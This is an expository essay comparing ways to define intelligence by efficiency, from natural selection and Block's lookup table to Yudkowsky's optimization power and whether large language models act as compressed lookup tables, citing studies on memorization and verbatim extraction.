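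Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. The gain per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. For asexual reproduction, k is one, and for sexual reproduction it is two if selection acts on both parents.

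Worden's limit has no factor of N because his model leaves out chance. Suppose a new gene appears in one of 100 individuals. To ensure that it takes over immediately, selection has to prevent the other 99 from breeding, and it gains only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection improves the odds of a takeover that might have happened by chance, and it can gain up to 100 bits per unit. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, organisms typically differed in fitness by only about 4%, yet selection maintained 88 bits across 1,000 positions, less than a tenth of a bit at each.

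If we count each life as a trial, none of these results makes selection look efficient per trial. With a million births per generation, Worden's one bit per generation is a millionth of a bit per birth, and MacKay's 10,000 bits is a hundredth of a bit. By comparison, random change on the lock with a display achieves about a third of a bit per trial.

### When small improvements lead nowhere

MacKay's model resembles the lock with a display, because each position helps or harms regardless of the others. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, compare this with the opposite extreme for a bacterium with five million DNA bases. If the bases don't interact, selection eventually reaches the best of all 4^5,000,000 possible genomes. If every base affects the value of every other, selection stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, at a genome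 that no single change can improve. By then, only about one base in 300,000 differs from the random starting genome.

Optimization power shows how large the gap is. The best possible genome has ten million bits of it. In the model with maximum interaction, fitness values are effectively independent random draws, and the final genome is fitter than all 15 million genomes that differ from it by one base. It is therefore about as good as the best of 15 million random picks, which amounts to roughly 24 bits. Yet any single mutation would harm it, so, as Peck and Waxman point out, someone who estimated information by counting the bases that selection protects would credit this mostly random genome with the full ten million bits.

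Natural selection may not reach even a local peak, a genome that no single mutation can improve. Artem Kaznatcheev, in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), distinguishes easy fitness landscapes, where populations find a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where finding one takes infeasibly long. Some hard landscapes have only one peak and a short uphill route to it from every starting point, but a population that takes improvements as they come can still follow an enormously long route. On more rugged landscapes, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can always find a peak quickly.

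If no method works, natural selection's failure is not evidence of low intelligence, just as the motor's slowness is not evidence of it when the lock has no display. But if there is a short route and selection takes a long one, a searcher that understood the landscape might do better.

### The tornado and Gödel's doubt

Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson answers that the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas the number of steps evolution needs to find a good solution in simulations often grows only polynomially. On the lock with a display, the tornado is like resetting all 20 switches at random each time, which takes 1,048,576 trials on average instead of 59.

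The logician Kurt Gödel had a more careful doubt. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher Hao Wang, he predicted that a mathematical theorem would disprove the mechanistic view of biology by showing that the laws of physics are extremely unlikely to form a human body from randomly scattered particles within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, but he admires the phrasing because Gödel asked whether evolution had enough time, not whether it could ever succeed. Nobody can answer that question by calculation, and Aaronson thinks complexity theory is hopelessly far from proving anything like Gödel's theorem.

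The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability concerns what kinds of behavior can evolve in a polynomial number of generations. In his model, an organism follows a rule that links conditions to responses, and selection depends only on how well each variant of the rule performs overall. Some rules that are easy to learn can't evolve efficiently. One is "respond if an odd number of certain conditions hold". With 20 conditions, there are 1,048,576 sets the rule might depend on. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, every wrong set gives the right response exactly half the time, so no wrong variant is better than another. A student who saw a few dozen examples could find the right set by solving simultaneous equations.

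This is good evidence that selection uses information poorly. The examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but selection acts only on each variant's overall success and can't infer the rule from the individual cases.

### What engineers could do with the same resources

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for ranking selection below people compares what each would produce with equal resources. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he writes that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products "overwhelmingly superior to biology". He doesn't explain where 10^44 comes from. In 1998 the microbiologist William Whitman and colleagues estimated that about 1.7 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells form each year. At that rate, 3.85 billion years would produce about 6.5 × 10^39 cells, so Yudkowsky's figure may be more than 10,000 times too high. The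 argument still holds with the lower figure, since no engineering project has had anything close to 10^39 trials.

Natural selection, whatever its faults, does far better than brute-force search, for which even 10^44 trials would be far too few. Testing 10^44 random genomes would yield about 146 bits, enough to specify 73 DNA bases. Peck and Waxman note that no known organism has a genome of fewer than 150,000 bases. If only one in a thousand of those bases (150) had to be exactly right, specifying them would take 300 bits, and finding them by chance would take about 10^46 times as many random genomes.

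Dividing bits by trials hides this. If we generously credit selection with ten million species and 100 million bits for each, it produced 10^15 bits, or 10^−29 bits per trial, while the motor gets 0.00004 bits per trial on the plain 20-bit lock. The motor scores higher only because its problem is so small. On a lock with 300 switches, it would need about 10^90 trials. Yudkowsky grants that dividing by resources is naive, and says that the engineer comparison ranks systems by how well they perform with the same resources. He accepts that this may leave some pairs of systems unranked.

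Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, so to compare it with human engineers, we can consider what it could do in the time they have had. Yudkowsky estimates that people began to accumulate knowledge in earnest about 400 years ago. That is 16 human generations, in which our species could gain about 16 bits at one bit per generation, or about 20 kilobytes at MacKay's rate. Over the same period, people went from windmills to spacecraft. This comparison depends on measuring time in years rather than generations, because bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would have time for ten million generations.

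Yudkowsky gives several reasons why engineers are so much faster. They can change many parts at once, design one part in anticipation of another, learn from a single test and work out where a problem lies. They can also copy each other. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes get no benefit from it, whereas a programmer can post new code for everyone to use. (Bacteria are a partial exception, since they can pass useful genes to other species.)

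A reader objected that blind trial and error may still be worthwhile if each trial uses few enough resources. Engineers do use genetic algorithms, which randomly alter candidate designs and keep the better ones, though the changes are no longer blind when a language model proposes them. However, reducing the resources needed for each trial makes a method practical without improving how well it uses each trial.

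The comparison also lets engineers start with brains that natural selection took billions of years to produce. How much their advantage over selection proves depends on whether those years should count as part of the engineers' design effort.

### Can evolution learn?

Biologists usually use "evolvability" to mean a population's capacity to produce variation that turns out to be useful, which is different from Valiant's meaning. This capacity can itself evolve. Sex brings together good genes from different parents. Some bacteria mutate faster under stress. Bodies keep their parts matched as they develop, so when a leg bone grows longer, the muscles and nerves around it grow too.

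In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution is a form of learning, and that this is more than a metaphor. One of their main examples is the network through which genes switch each other on and off. Suppose animals do well with two long legs in some environments and two short legs in others, but never with legs of different lengths. Selection strengthens the connections that make both legs grow together, so later mutations tend to change both legs at once. Watson and Szathmáry compare this to a simple neural network, which learns by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. In simulations, gene networks that had evolved to produce several patterns could also produce new combinations of those patterns' features.

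The lock example shows how much this can help. Suppose the switches form ten neighboring pairs, and both switches in a pair always have the same correct position. If a population has faced many such locks, selection could favor mutations that flip a whole pair. If the next lock has a display and starts with five pairs wrong, it would take about 23 trials instead of 59. Without a display, a motor that always set both switches in a pair to the same position would need about 512 trials instead of 524,288.

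Watson and Szathmáry argue that natural selection can favor changes that become useful only later, even though it has no foresight. They point out that learners don't see future examples either, but still do well on new examples that resemble old ones. Populations can do the same in new environments that resemble past ones.

Yudkowsky agrees that the search has improved, but in blog posts from 2008 he distinguished its structure, which changed when sex appeared, from its products, such as dinosaurs and cats. He argued that such changes were rare and that the structure otherwise stayed much the same for very long periods.

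This reply is reasonable for sex but weaker for gene networks, which can keep changing in every lineage. A better reply is that selection's record already includes the benefits of evolvability. Even with sex, gene networks and everything else it had acquired, evolution took 3.85 billion years to produce what we see. Learning helps explain how evolution did so much, but we can't count it as a further achievement. It may mean, though, that recent evolution is more efficient than the 3.85-billion-year average suggests.

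Brains are a different kind of improvement, because they learn within a lifetime. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that physics limits how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that evolved learning can overcome this limit. A rat that discovers which of two doors hides food gains one bit in a few seconds. By Worden's limit, that is the most a whole species can gain in a generation if each couple has four offspring. The rat's quick learning doesn't speed up the process that produced rats, but an inefficient process can have an efficient product. A chess endgame table, for example, gives instant answers but takes a very long search to build.

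### What would count as success?

Natural selection produced both bees that build hives and beavers that build dams, as well as flight, sonar and photosynthesis. By Yudkowsky's requirement of ability across domains, it looks like the most general optimizer known.

However, this counts the history of every species as the work of a single optimizer. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky writes that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Fox genes spread if they help foxes catch rabbits, and rabbit genes spread if they help rabbits escape. He contrasts this with designing a toaster oven, where he doesn't include one part to get electricity to the coils and another to prevent it. If we count each population separately, each optimizer has a much narrower range, because most populations can't use what others have evolved.

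Optimization power also requires a ranking of outcomes. For one population in a stable environment, we can rank genomes by how many offspring they lead to. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher seemed to extend this to evolution in general with a theorem that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance, which is never negative. The mathematician John Baez explains in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) that average fitness follows this rule only under very restrictive conditions. The part of the change in average fitness that comes from fitter types becoming more common does equal the variance. But the fitness of each type also changes as the populations around it change, and this can lower the average by more than selection raises it. For example, a tree that outgrows its neighbors gets more light, but once all the trees are tall, each gets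 about as much light as before and has a taller trunk to maintain.

Selection sometimes replaces types in a cycle, so that no ranking can place each type above the one it replaced. Among the side-blotched lizards of California, males with orange throats take over the territories of males with blue throats. Blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones to mate. Each type becomes common in turn, so a population can go through three replacements, each favored by selection at the time, and end up where it started.

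Hledík and colleagues avoid the need for a goal by comparing what happens under selection with what would happen without it. Because their measure doesn't refer to a goal, it can show how strongly selection has shaped a population but not whether the result is any good.

Comparing engineers with natural selection also requires a goal, because "superior to biology" could mean better for people or better at leaving descendants. Engineers would win easily if the task were to cross an ocean in a day. But selection favors only reproductive success, and bacteria are extremely hard to beat at that, so a fair comparison would require engineers to design something that outbreeds them.

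## Does any way of counting resources give the right verdict on all three cases?

An efficiency-based definition is supposed to explain why a lookup table, an exhaustive search and natural selection all rank well below a person, however much they achieve. Whether it succeeds depends on which resources it counts.

| Case | Running time | Trials | Memory | Program length | Construction cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
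| Block's lookup table | One lookup per reply | One per reply | About 10^750 stored conversations | A short matching rule, plus the tape | Someone has to think up every reply |
| Exhaustive search of the 20-bit lock | Six days at one trial per second | 524,288 on average | 20 bits, for the current setting | Very short | Almost none |
| Natural selection | 3.85 billion years | Perhaps 6.5 × 10^39 cells | The genomes of living organisms | Very short | None, since it needs no designer |

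No single column excludes all three cases, so a definition has to combine at least two columns, such as trials and memory.

### Trading memory for trials

To add trials to memory, we need to know how many trials one stored bit is worth, and much depends on the answer. Suppose there are 1,048,576 locks, each with its own 20-bit label and 20-bit setting, and the settings follow no rule. A table of all the settings takes 1,048,576 × 20, or 20,971,520 bits (about 2.6 megabytes), and opens any lock with one lookup. The motor stores no settings and needs 524,288 trials per lock. Machines in between store the first few bits of each setting and search for the rest.

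| Digits stored per lock | Stored bits | Average trials per opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | about 524,288 |
| 5 | 5,242,880 | about 16,384 |
| 10 | 10,485,760 | about 512 |
| 15 | 15,728,640 | about 16 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 1 |

Every machine in the table achieves 20 bits of optimization power per lock. Suppose each lock needs opening once. If we count storing one bit as equal to one trial, the machines that store 18 or 19 digits use the fewest resources. If we count it as a thousand trials, the machine that stores nine digits uses the fewest. If we count it as a million, the motor does, because it stores nothing. The ranking therefore depends on how many trials we treat as equal to a stored bit, and nothing about the machines determines the right number.

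*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes a formal measure in which agents score higher for using fewer resources, with memory, time and energy combined for simplicity. It also suggests treating each resource as a separate goal and balancing it against the others. That avoids setting the resources' relative weights in advance, but somebody still has to decide how to balance them.

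### Construction cost and reuse

Something had to find the settings before they could go in the table. If the motor found them, it needed about 5.5 × 10^11 trials, or some 17,000 years at one per second. We can add these trials to the ones the table needs in use, and see what happens as people open each lock more often.

| Openings per lock | Construction trials per opening | Bits per trial, construction included |
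| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 524,288 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 13 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 20 |

After one opening per lock, the table scores no better than the motor, which seems right, since the table is only the motor plus a record of its results. After a million openings per lock, it scores more than 300,000 times higher, although neither its contents nor the way it works has changed. A score that rises with use is a strange measure of the table's intelligence, though it may show whether the table was worth building.

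Block's table is too large for reuse to make it efficient. If eight billion people each held a one-hour conversation with it every hour for a billion years, they would hold about 10^23 conversations. The programmers would have prepared about 10^727 conversations for each one that took place. It would take far less work to wait for a question and then think of an answer, as people do.

*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a proposed measure of consciousness. The measure divides the output that a system successfully produces over a fixed period by the size of its stored replies. As the table covers longer inputs, the stored replies can multiply much faster than the output anyone uses, so the score approaches zero. Without a fixed period, a small table such as the one for the locks could raise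 its score by staying in service longer.

Some measures count only the resources a system uses at one stage. *Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) proposes a Turing test that also counts the energy spent answering the questions. If looking up a reply takes little energy, Block's table could do very well on this test, because the programmers' work was done before the test began and isn't counted.

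Even a measure of the energy used in learning can leave out a resource, blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure how many bits about its environment a system learns per joule. They show that this figure can grow without limit if it excludes the supply of blank memory. A system can copy information onto a blank register by reversible steps, which in principle can release arbitrarily little heat. If the system has to erase and reuse its own memory, it can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. Efficiency figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same boundary around the system, and Block's blank tape should count as a resource even before anyone writes on it.

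### Hanson's objection to dividing

Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's ratio in October 2008. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes him as saying that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense". He suggested using a production function instead, which economists use to describe how much a factory produces with given amounts of labor, machinery and materials. For a mind, the function would give its output on a particular task for any combination of inputs, and so would show how much the output rises when a single input increases slightly.

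The lock with a display shows what this adds. With 1,000 trials, the tester from the section on exhaustive search can be sure of opening a lock with up to 999 switches, while the motor can be sure of opening one with up to nine. Doubling the budget to 2,000 trials raises the tester's limit to 1,999 switches but the motor's only to ten. A single figure for bits per trial does not show this difference, because the tester's figure stays close to one as the budget doubles, while the motor's falls from 0.009 to 0.005.

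Yudkowsky conceded most of the point. He called division "a very naive method" and later "handwaving", and said he had meant it mainly as a reminder to pay attention to resources. In his own counterexample, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

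He didn't explain why, but the arithmetic supports him. A target worth 80 bits is 2^40, or about a trillion, times smaller than one worth 40 bits. If the first mind searched blindly, twice as many operations would give it only one more bit, for a total of 41. But if the problem split into two independent parts worth 40 bits each, two copies of the first mind could solve it with two trillion operations, and the equal ratios would be fair. So we can't interpret the ratio without knowing how the problem is built. A reader added that nobody had said how well either mind would do with the other's resources, which is the information a production function contains.

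But Yudkowsky didn't think that production functions solved the problem. He pointed out that measuring how much output rises with a little more of one input is also a division, and asked why it was so much less naive. (It does at least allow the rate to change as the budget grows.) His stronger objection was about value. Economists can add up very different goods by using market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and stupid hedge funds will set them badly. We can't infer the values from the mind's own preferences either. If a mind would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be half as good at using processing. Information is also hard to value, since a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. Hanson admitted that it was hard to group different tasks and inputs together, and to say which of the inputs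 should count as the system's intelligence.

Production functions have nevertheless proved useful for individual tasks. Yudkowsky reports in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in its rating. The same program therefore gets fewer rating points per operation on faster hardware. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) treats an AI system's ability to compress short stories as a curve. The system tries between one and 64 candidate summaries of a story and keeps the one that gives the shortest code from which it can acceptably reconstruct the story. More candidates usually give shorter codes, with diminishing returns.

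### A trivial task worth 9,999,999 bits

Efficiency can also be measured by comparing the resources a system uses with those a random search would use, instead of dividing achievement by resources. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, do this for living things. They divide the resources a random search would use by those the organism uses and take the base-ten logarithm, so each point represents a tenfold saving. They estimate that amoebas navigating by chemical signals and flatworms regrowing their heads are between 200 and 10^21 times as efficient as random search.

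On the 20-switch lock with a display, picking settings at random takes 1,048,576 trials on average. The motor needs half as many and scores 0.3. The tester scores 4.7. The method that resembles natural selection, which makes random changes and keeps them unless they make things worse, scores 4.2. So the formula correctly scores brute force near zero, but it also gives a stored answer 6.0, the highest possible score, unless we count the trials it took to find that answer.

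A more basic problem is that both this formula and Yudkowsky's ratio compare results with random picks. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated the problem with two tasks in a comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One program has to output ten million identical bits, and another has to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs satisfy the first task, so a correct answer is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs satisfy the second, so the song is worth fewer bits, although it is plainly harder to write.

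Dividing by resources makes Ord's example worse. A program that prints ten million zeros has a saving over random search of about three million points on the scale used for amoebas and flatworms. It needs only a few lines of code and hardly any time to run, so the ratio of its saving to its resources is enormous.

Yudkowsky replied that the task looks easy only because we see the pattern and invent the short program without noticing the effort. He argued that someone who saw no pattern and had only a yes-or-no tester would find it terribly hard. Another reader objected that this changes the problem, because with a tester that scored each attempt, the repeated bits would again be much easier than the song. The two testers are like a lock without a display and a lock with one. The yes-or-no tester turns Ord's task into a plain lock with ten million switches, where everyone can only guess.

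Yudkowsky's more useful suggestion was to ask how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. One way to build this into the measure is to compare a result with the output of a random program instead of a random string. If a 100-bit program prints ten million zeros, a random program will do so at least once in 2^100 attempts on average, so the task is worth at most 100 bits. This deals with Ord's example but loses the simple counting that made the original measure attractive. Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, so the new figure is usually impossible to calculate exactly.

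### Ranking systems at equal resources

Yudkowsky conceded that he had no good ratio and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of systems unranked. One system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

A similar idea is much less useful. *Living Together* (2017) suggests that if two agents have the same goal and the same information, the one that achieves the goal with fewer resources is more intelligent. For example, the direct route to a lost ball is usually the intelligent one because it takes less energy, though a detour may use fewer resources overall if the ball is in an angry neighbor's garden. But without a way to weigh different resources against each other, using "fewer" resources has to mean using no more of any of them. This leaves all three cases unranked relative to a person. A person can't rank above Block's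 table, which needs less running time, above the motor, which needs less memory, or above natural selection, which has a shorter program.

Yudkowsky's version does better because it gives both systems the same budget and then compares what they achieve:

- **Lookup table.** Suppose a conversation table gets as much memory as a human brain, about 10^14 bits by Choi's estimate. At Shieber's figure of one bit of information per character, it can cover about 47 characters of conversation, or ten words. A person with that much memory can talk all day.

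- **Exhaustive search.** On a lock with a display and 40 switches, the tester opens the lock within 41 trials. With the same number of trials, the motor has one chance in 27 billion. In chess, a grandmaster seldom examines more than 100 branches, whereas an exhaustive searcher limited to 100 positions couldn't even look two half-moves ahead, since a typical position allows about 1,225 such sequences.

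- **Natural selection.** Over the past 400 years, engineers have far outdone selection on most tasks that people care about. Nobody can run the comparison over billions of years.

Another, more general reason to expect these results is that people can copy the other methods. A person given the motor's trials can step through the settings, a person given the finished table can look up the replies, and engineers can breed animals or run genetic algorithms. With the same resources, people should therefore do at least as well as any of the three, and they do better whenever they notice something the mechanical method ignores.

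Suppose the setting of each lock in the family is its label written backward. With a memory of 100,000 bits, a table can hold 5,000 of the settings, which covers about half a percent of the locks. A person who notices the pattern can write it down in one line and open them all. If the settings follow no rule, a person with the full table can do no better than the machine that reads it.

This is the best result for the three cases so far, but it has two weaknesses. First, the comparison needs a budget large enough for both systems to work at all. A hundred bits of memory are plenty for the motor and far too few for a person, so the motor ranks higher at that budget. Second, to give Block's table less memory, somebody has to decide which conversations to delete. Replacing a million entries with a rule produces a different machine, even though the two may behave identically, as McDermott's conversion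 of a program into a table shows. The ordering therefore compares methods of solving a problem, and we have to specify the method before we can change its budget.

### Thermostats, phones and supercomputers

A ratio of achievement to resources also has the opposite fault of overrating small systems that use few resources. Suppose a thermostat uses a hundredth of a watt to keep a room in the best of 32 temperature bands, an achievement worth five bits. A person who watches a thermometer and adjusts the heater does equally well. But a human brain uses about 20 watts, according to Takahashi and Hayashi, so the thermostat's ratio is about 2,000 times higher.

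Yudkowsky's requirement of ability across domains helps here. The thermostat can't do anything else, while a person can do thousands of other things. If we add up the bits from different tasks, the person needs 10,000 bits to match the thermostat, which is 500 tasks as hard as opening the 20-bit lock. Most adults could probably manage that, but it would be absurd if whether they are more intelligent than a thermostat depended on the exact number.

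Considering breadth doesn't help when both systems have it. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader, and another on a phone that thinks like a second-grader and uses a thousandth of the resources. The phone program has the better ratio of achievement to resources unless the third-grade program achieves at least a thousand times as much. But people would ordinarily call the supercomputer program more intelligent and the phone program an impressive piece of engineering.

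Upgrades produce the same oddity. Suppose an engineer doubles an AI's optimization power by tripling its resources, and does this ten times. The AI is now 1,024 times as powerful but uses 59,049 times the resources, so its ratio is less than 2% of what it was. By this measure, the upgrades have made it far less intelligent. A defender can answer that we should count only the resources a task requires, since someone who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after inheriting a million. If the upgraded AI can still do its old tasks with the same resources as before, it has lost nothing, and only the new tasks have a low ratio. This is a fair reply, but it requires scoring each task separately instead of giving the whole system one score.

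Ranking programs at equal resources gives a more sensible answer about the phone. When both programs run on the supercomputer, the phone program may use the extra power well enough to overtake its rival and deserve the higher rank. If it can't use the extra power, it wins on the phone and loses on the supercomputer, so neither program ranks above the other overall. People would still call one of them more intelligent, so the ranking leaves out part of what they mean by the word.

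One could also stop rewarding systems for using few resources and penalize only those that use far more than a person does. This rule gives the thermostat credit for only five bits, and it penalizes Block's table, a long exhaustive search and natural selection. But it doesn't penalize the table for the family of locks, which takes up only 2.6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the storage in a human brain, even though it finds its answers the same way Block's table does.

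### Power and efficiency

The cases of the phone and the upgraded AI suggest that intelligence is a kind of capability, and that efficiency is a separate virtue. On this view, the supercomputer program is more intelligent because it can solve harder problems, however much electricity it uses.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, because by that definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived". Patel argues that political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though a country with many people like him could build an empire. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* similarly distinguishes intelligence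 from money, physical strength, friends in high places and charisma, which also help people achieve their goals.

Measuring achievement alone overrates dictators like Stalin, who achieved so much by using the labor of millions of other people. Someone else with the same authority might have achieved as much or more. Dividing achievement by the resources used overrates thermostats instead. Comparing people at equal resources avoids both mistakes, but historians can't test what Trevithick would have achieved with Stalin's resources.

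In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) reports capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the average chance that a system succeeds across a range of environments. Efficiency is the amount of useful information it gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. In one example, two agents each see two bits, one that shows the safe action and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, and the other memorizes all four combinations. Both perform perfectly in training and gain one useful bit, but the memorizer uses 24 units of energy and the rule learner 16, so the memorizer's efficiency is a third lower. When the number of irrelevant bits varies between one and four, the rule learner's average success stays at 100%, while the memorizer's is 54%.

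The difference in success is better evidence of what is wrong with memorizing than the difference in energy, which follows from an assumption that the memorizer erases three bits per training episode and the rule learner only two. Djordjevic also points out that a trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency but not necessarily zero intelligence. This caveat is sensible, but it means that this kind of efficiency can't distinguish a finished lookup table from an expert with nothing left to learn. Only the capability score can do that, and only if the tests include situations the table doesn't cover.

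### What each measure is good for

Total power is the right measure for someone worried about what an AI might do. If a machine can build a Dyson sphere, a huge structure that collects a star's energy, it hardly matters whether we call the machine intelligent. Yudkowsky made the point about total power in *Optimization*, alongside his proposal to divide power by resources, and went further in 2013. He kept "efficient cross-domain optimization" as his definition but said that he had devised it for other purposes and that it might not suit a study of how quickly AI could improve itself. He also noted that the size of the target a system hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe.

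He gives an example of a misleading definition. Someone could define self-improvement as an increase in the length of the shortest program that describes an isolated system, and then prove that this length can only grow extremely slowly. The proof would be correct, but it would give no reason to think that a machine can't rewrite its code and become dangerous.

An AI's power isn't fixed either, because it depends on the resources the AI can get. An efficient system with little compute may be harmless until somebody gives it more. Estimating that risk requires the whole curve of performance against resources, which is the production function that Hanson asked for. An engineer choosing between two programs usually needs only the part of that curve near the resources available.

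Energy per answer is useful to anyone paying for electricity or worried about its environmental effects, and that worry is one of Winchell's reasons for wanting a new Turing test. The resources used to build a system matter more to someone who wants to know where the thinking took place. For the table that opens the locks, they include the work of finding the settings. That would have been the clever part, but a motor found them by stepping through every possibility.

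Learning efficiency is a good guide to how a system will cope with a task nobody prepared it for. But *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based entirely on learning efficiency, partly because they could encourage researchers to improve it and neglect what AI systems can do on specific, meaningful tasks. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs would want the one that makes fewer mistakes, even if that program needed a thousand times as many training examples.

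## Is a large language model a compressed lookup table?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The program splits a prompt such as "The cat sat on the" into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of layers, each of which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The program uses the last list to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks a likely one, perhaps "mat", adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on billions of stored numbers called parameters. During training, the developers repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in an enormous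 collection of text.

Training could turn a model's parameters into something like Block's table, even though nobody writes answers into them by hand. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this phrase may describe only the task, since every language model combines words according to how they occur together in texts. It may also describe the method, if the model looks up stored sequences and chooses among them at random. Only a model that works by lookup would resemble Blockhead.

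### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits, and no rule could help predict it. If 100 bits are enough to correct a trained model's predictions of a string, the model's parameters must hold the other 604. Total storage rose as the researchers added strings, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this result and an earlier estimate of about two bits, based on invented facts, and gives a range of two to four.

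The models in the random-string experiments had at most 20 million parameters. If the same rate holds for a model with a trillion parameters, that model can store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Choi's version of Block's table, with one reply for each of 10^400 possible 100-word inputs, takes about 10^403 bits. If the table left out nonsensical inputs, it would still need about 10^150 replies, at Shieber's figure of five bits per word. A trillion-parameter model that stored nothing but 100-word replies could hold about seven billion of them, enough to cover every ordinary English input of up to about six words.

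A model can't even store all the text it learned from. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits for each token, whereas storing ordinary English takes roughly four bits per token.

So a language model can't be a full table, but it could still be the hybrid Block suggested, which combines a few trees with tricks like ELIZA's. It might store answers to common questions and handle the rest with shallow patterns, such as subtracting whenever a word problem mentions "left over". McDermott objected that some tricks may amount to thinking. We therefore have to ask how much of a model's behavior comes from stored answers, how much from shallow patterns and how much from general procedures.

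We can test this with the family of 1,048,576 locks from the previous section. Storing all their settings takes about 21 million bits, or 5.8 million parameters at the measured rate. Suppose we train a network of that size on half of the locks. If the settings follow no rule, it can open only the locks whose settings it has stored. If each setting is the lock's label written backward, a network that has found the rule can open every lock, while one that has only stored settings still fails on the half it wasn't trained on. Both networks would get perfect scores on the locks they trained on, so we can distinguish them only by testing them on the other half.

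### Text that models repeat word for word

Models do store some long passages exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

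The results differed enormously between books. The figures below give the share of each book that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely passage had about a one in 10^16 chance of being generated. Lucky guessing is therefore an implausible explanation for the *Harry Potter* result.

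The larger Llama model can reproduce nearly all 304 pages of the book from its first few words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the model's probabilities are so concentrated on the next word of the book that the output follows the text. For this one book, the model works much like a lookup table. But at five bits per word, the book's roughly 80,000 words amount to about 400,000 bits, less than two millionths of what the model can store. This example therefore tells us little about what the rest of the parameters do.

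How often models copy also depends on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) took three models whose training text is public and searched all of it for matches with the models' output.

| Prompt | Outputs with a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
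| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

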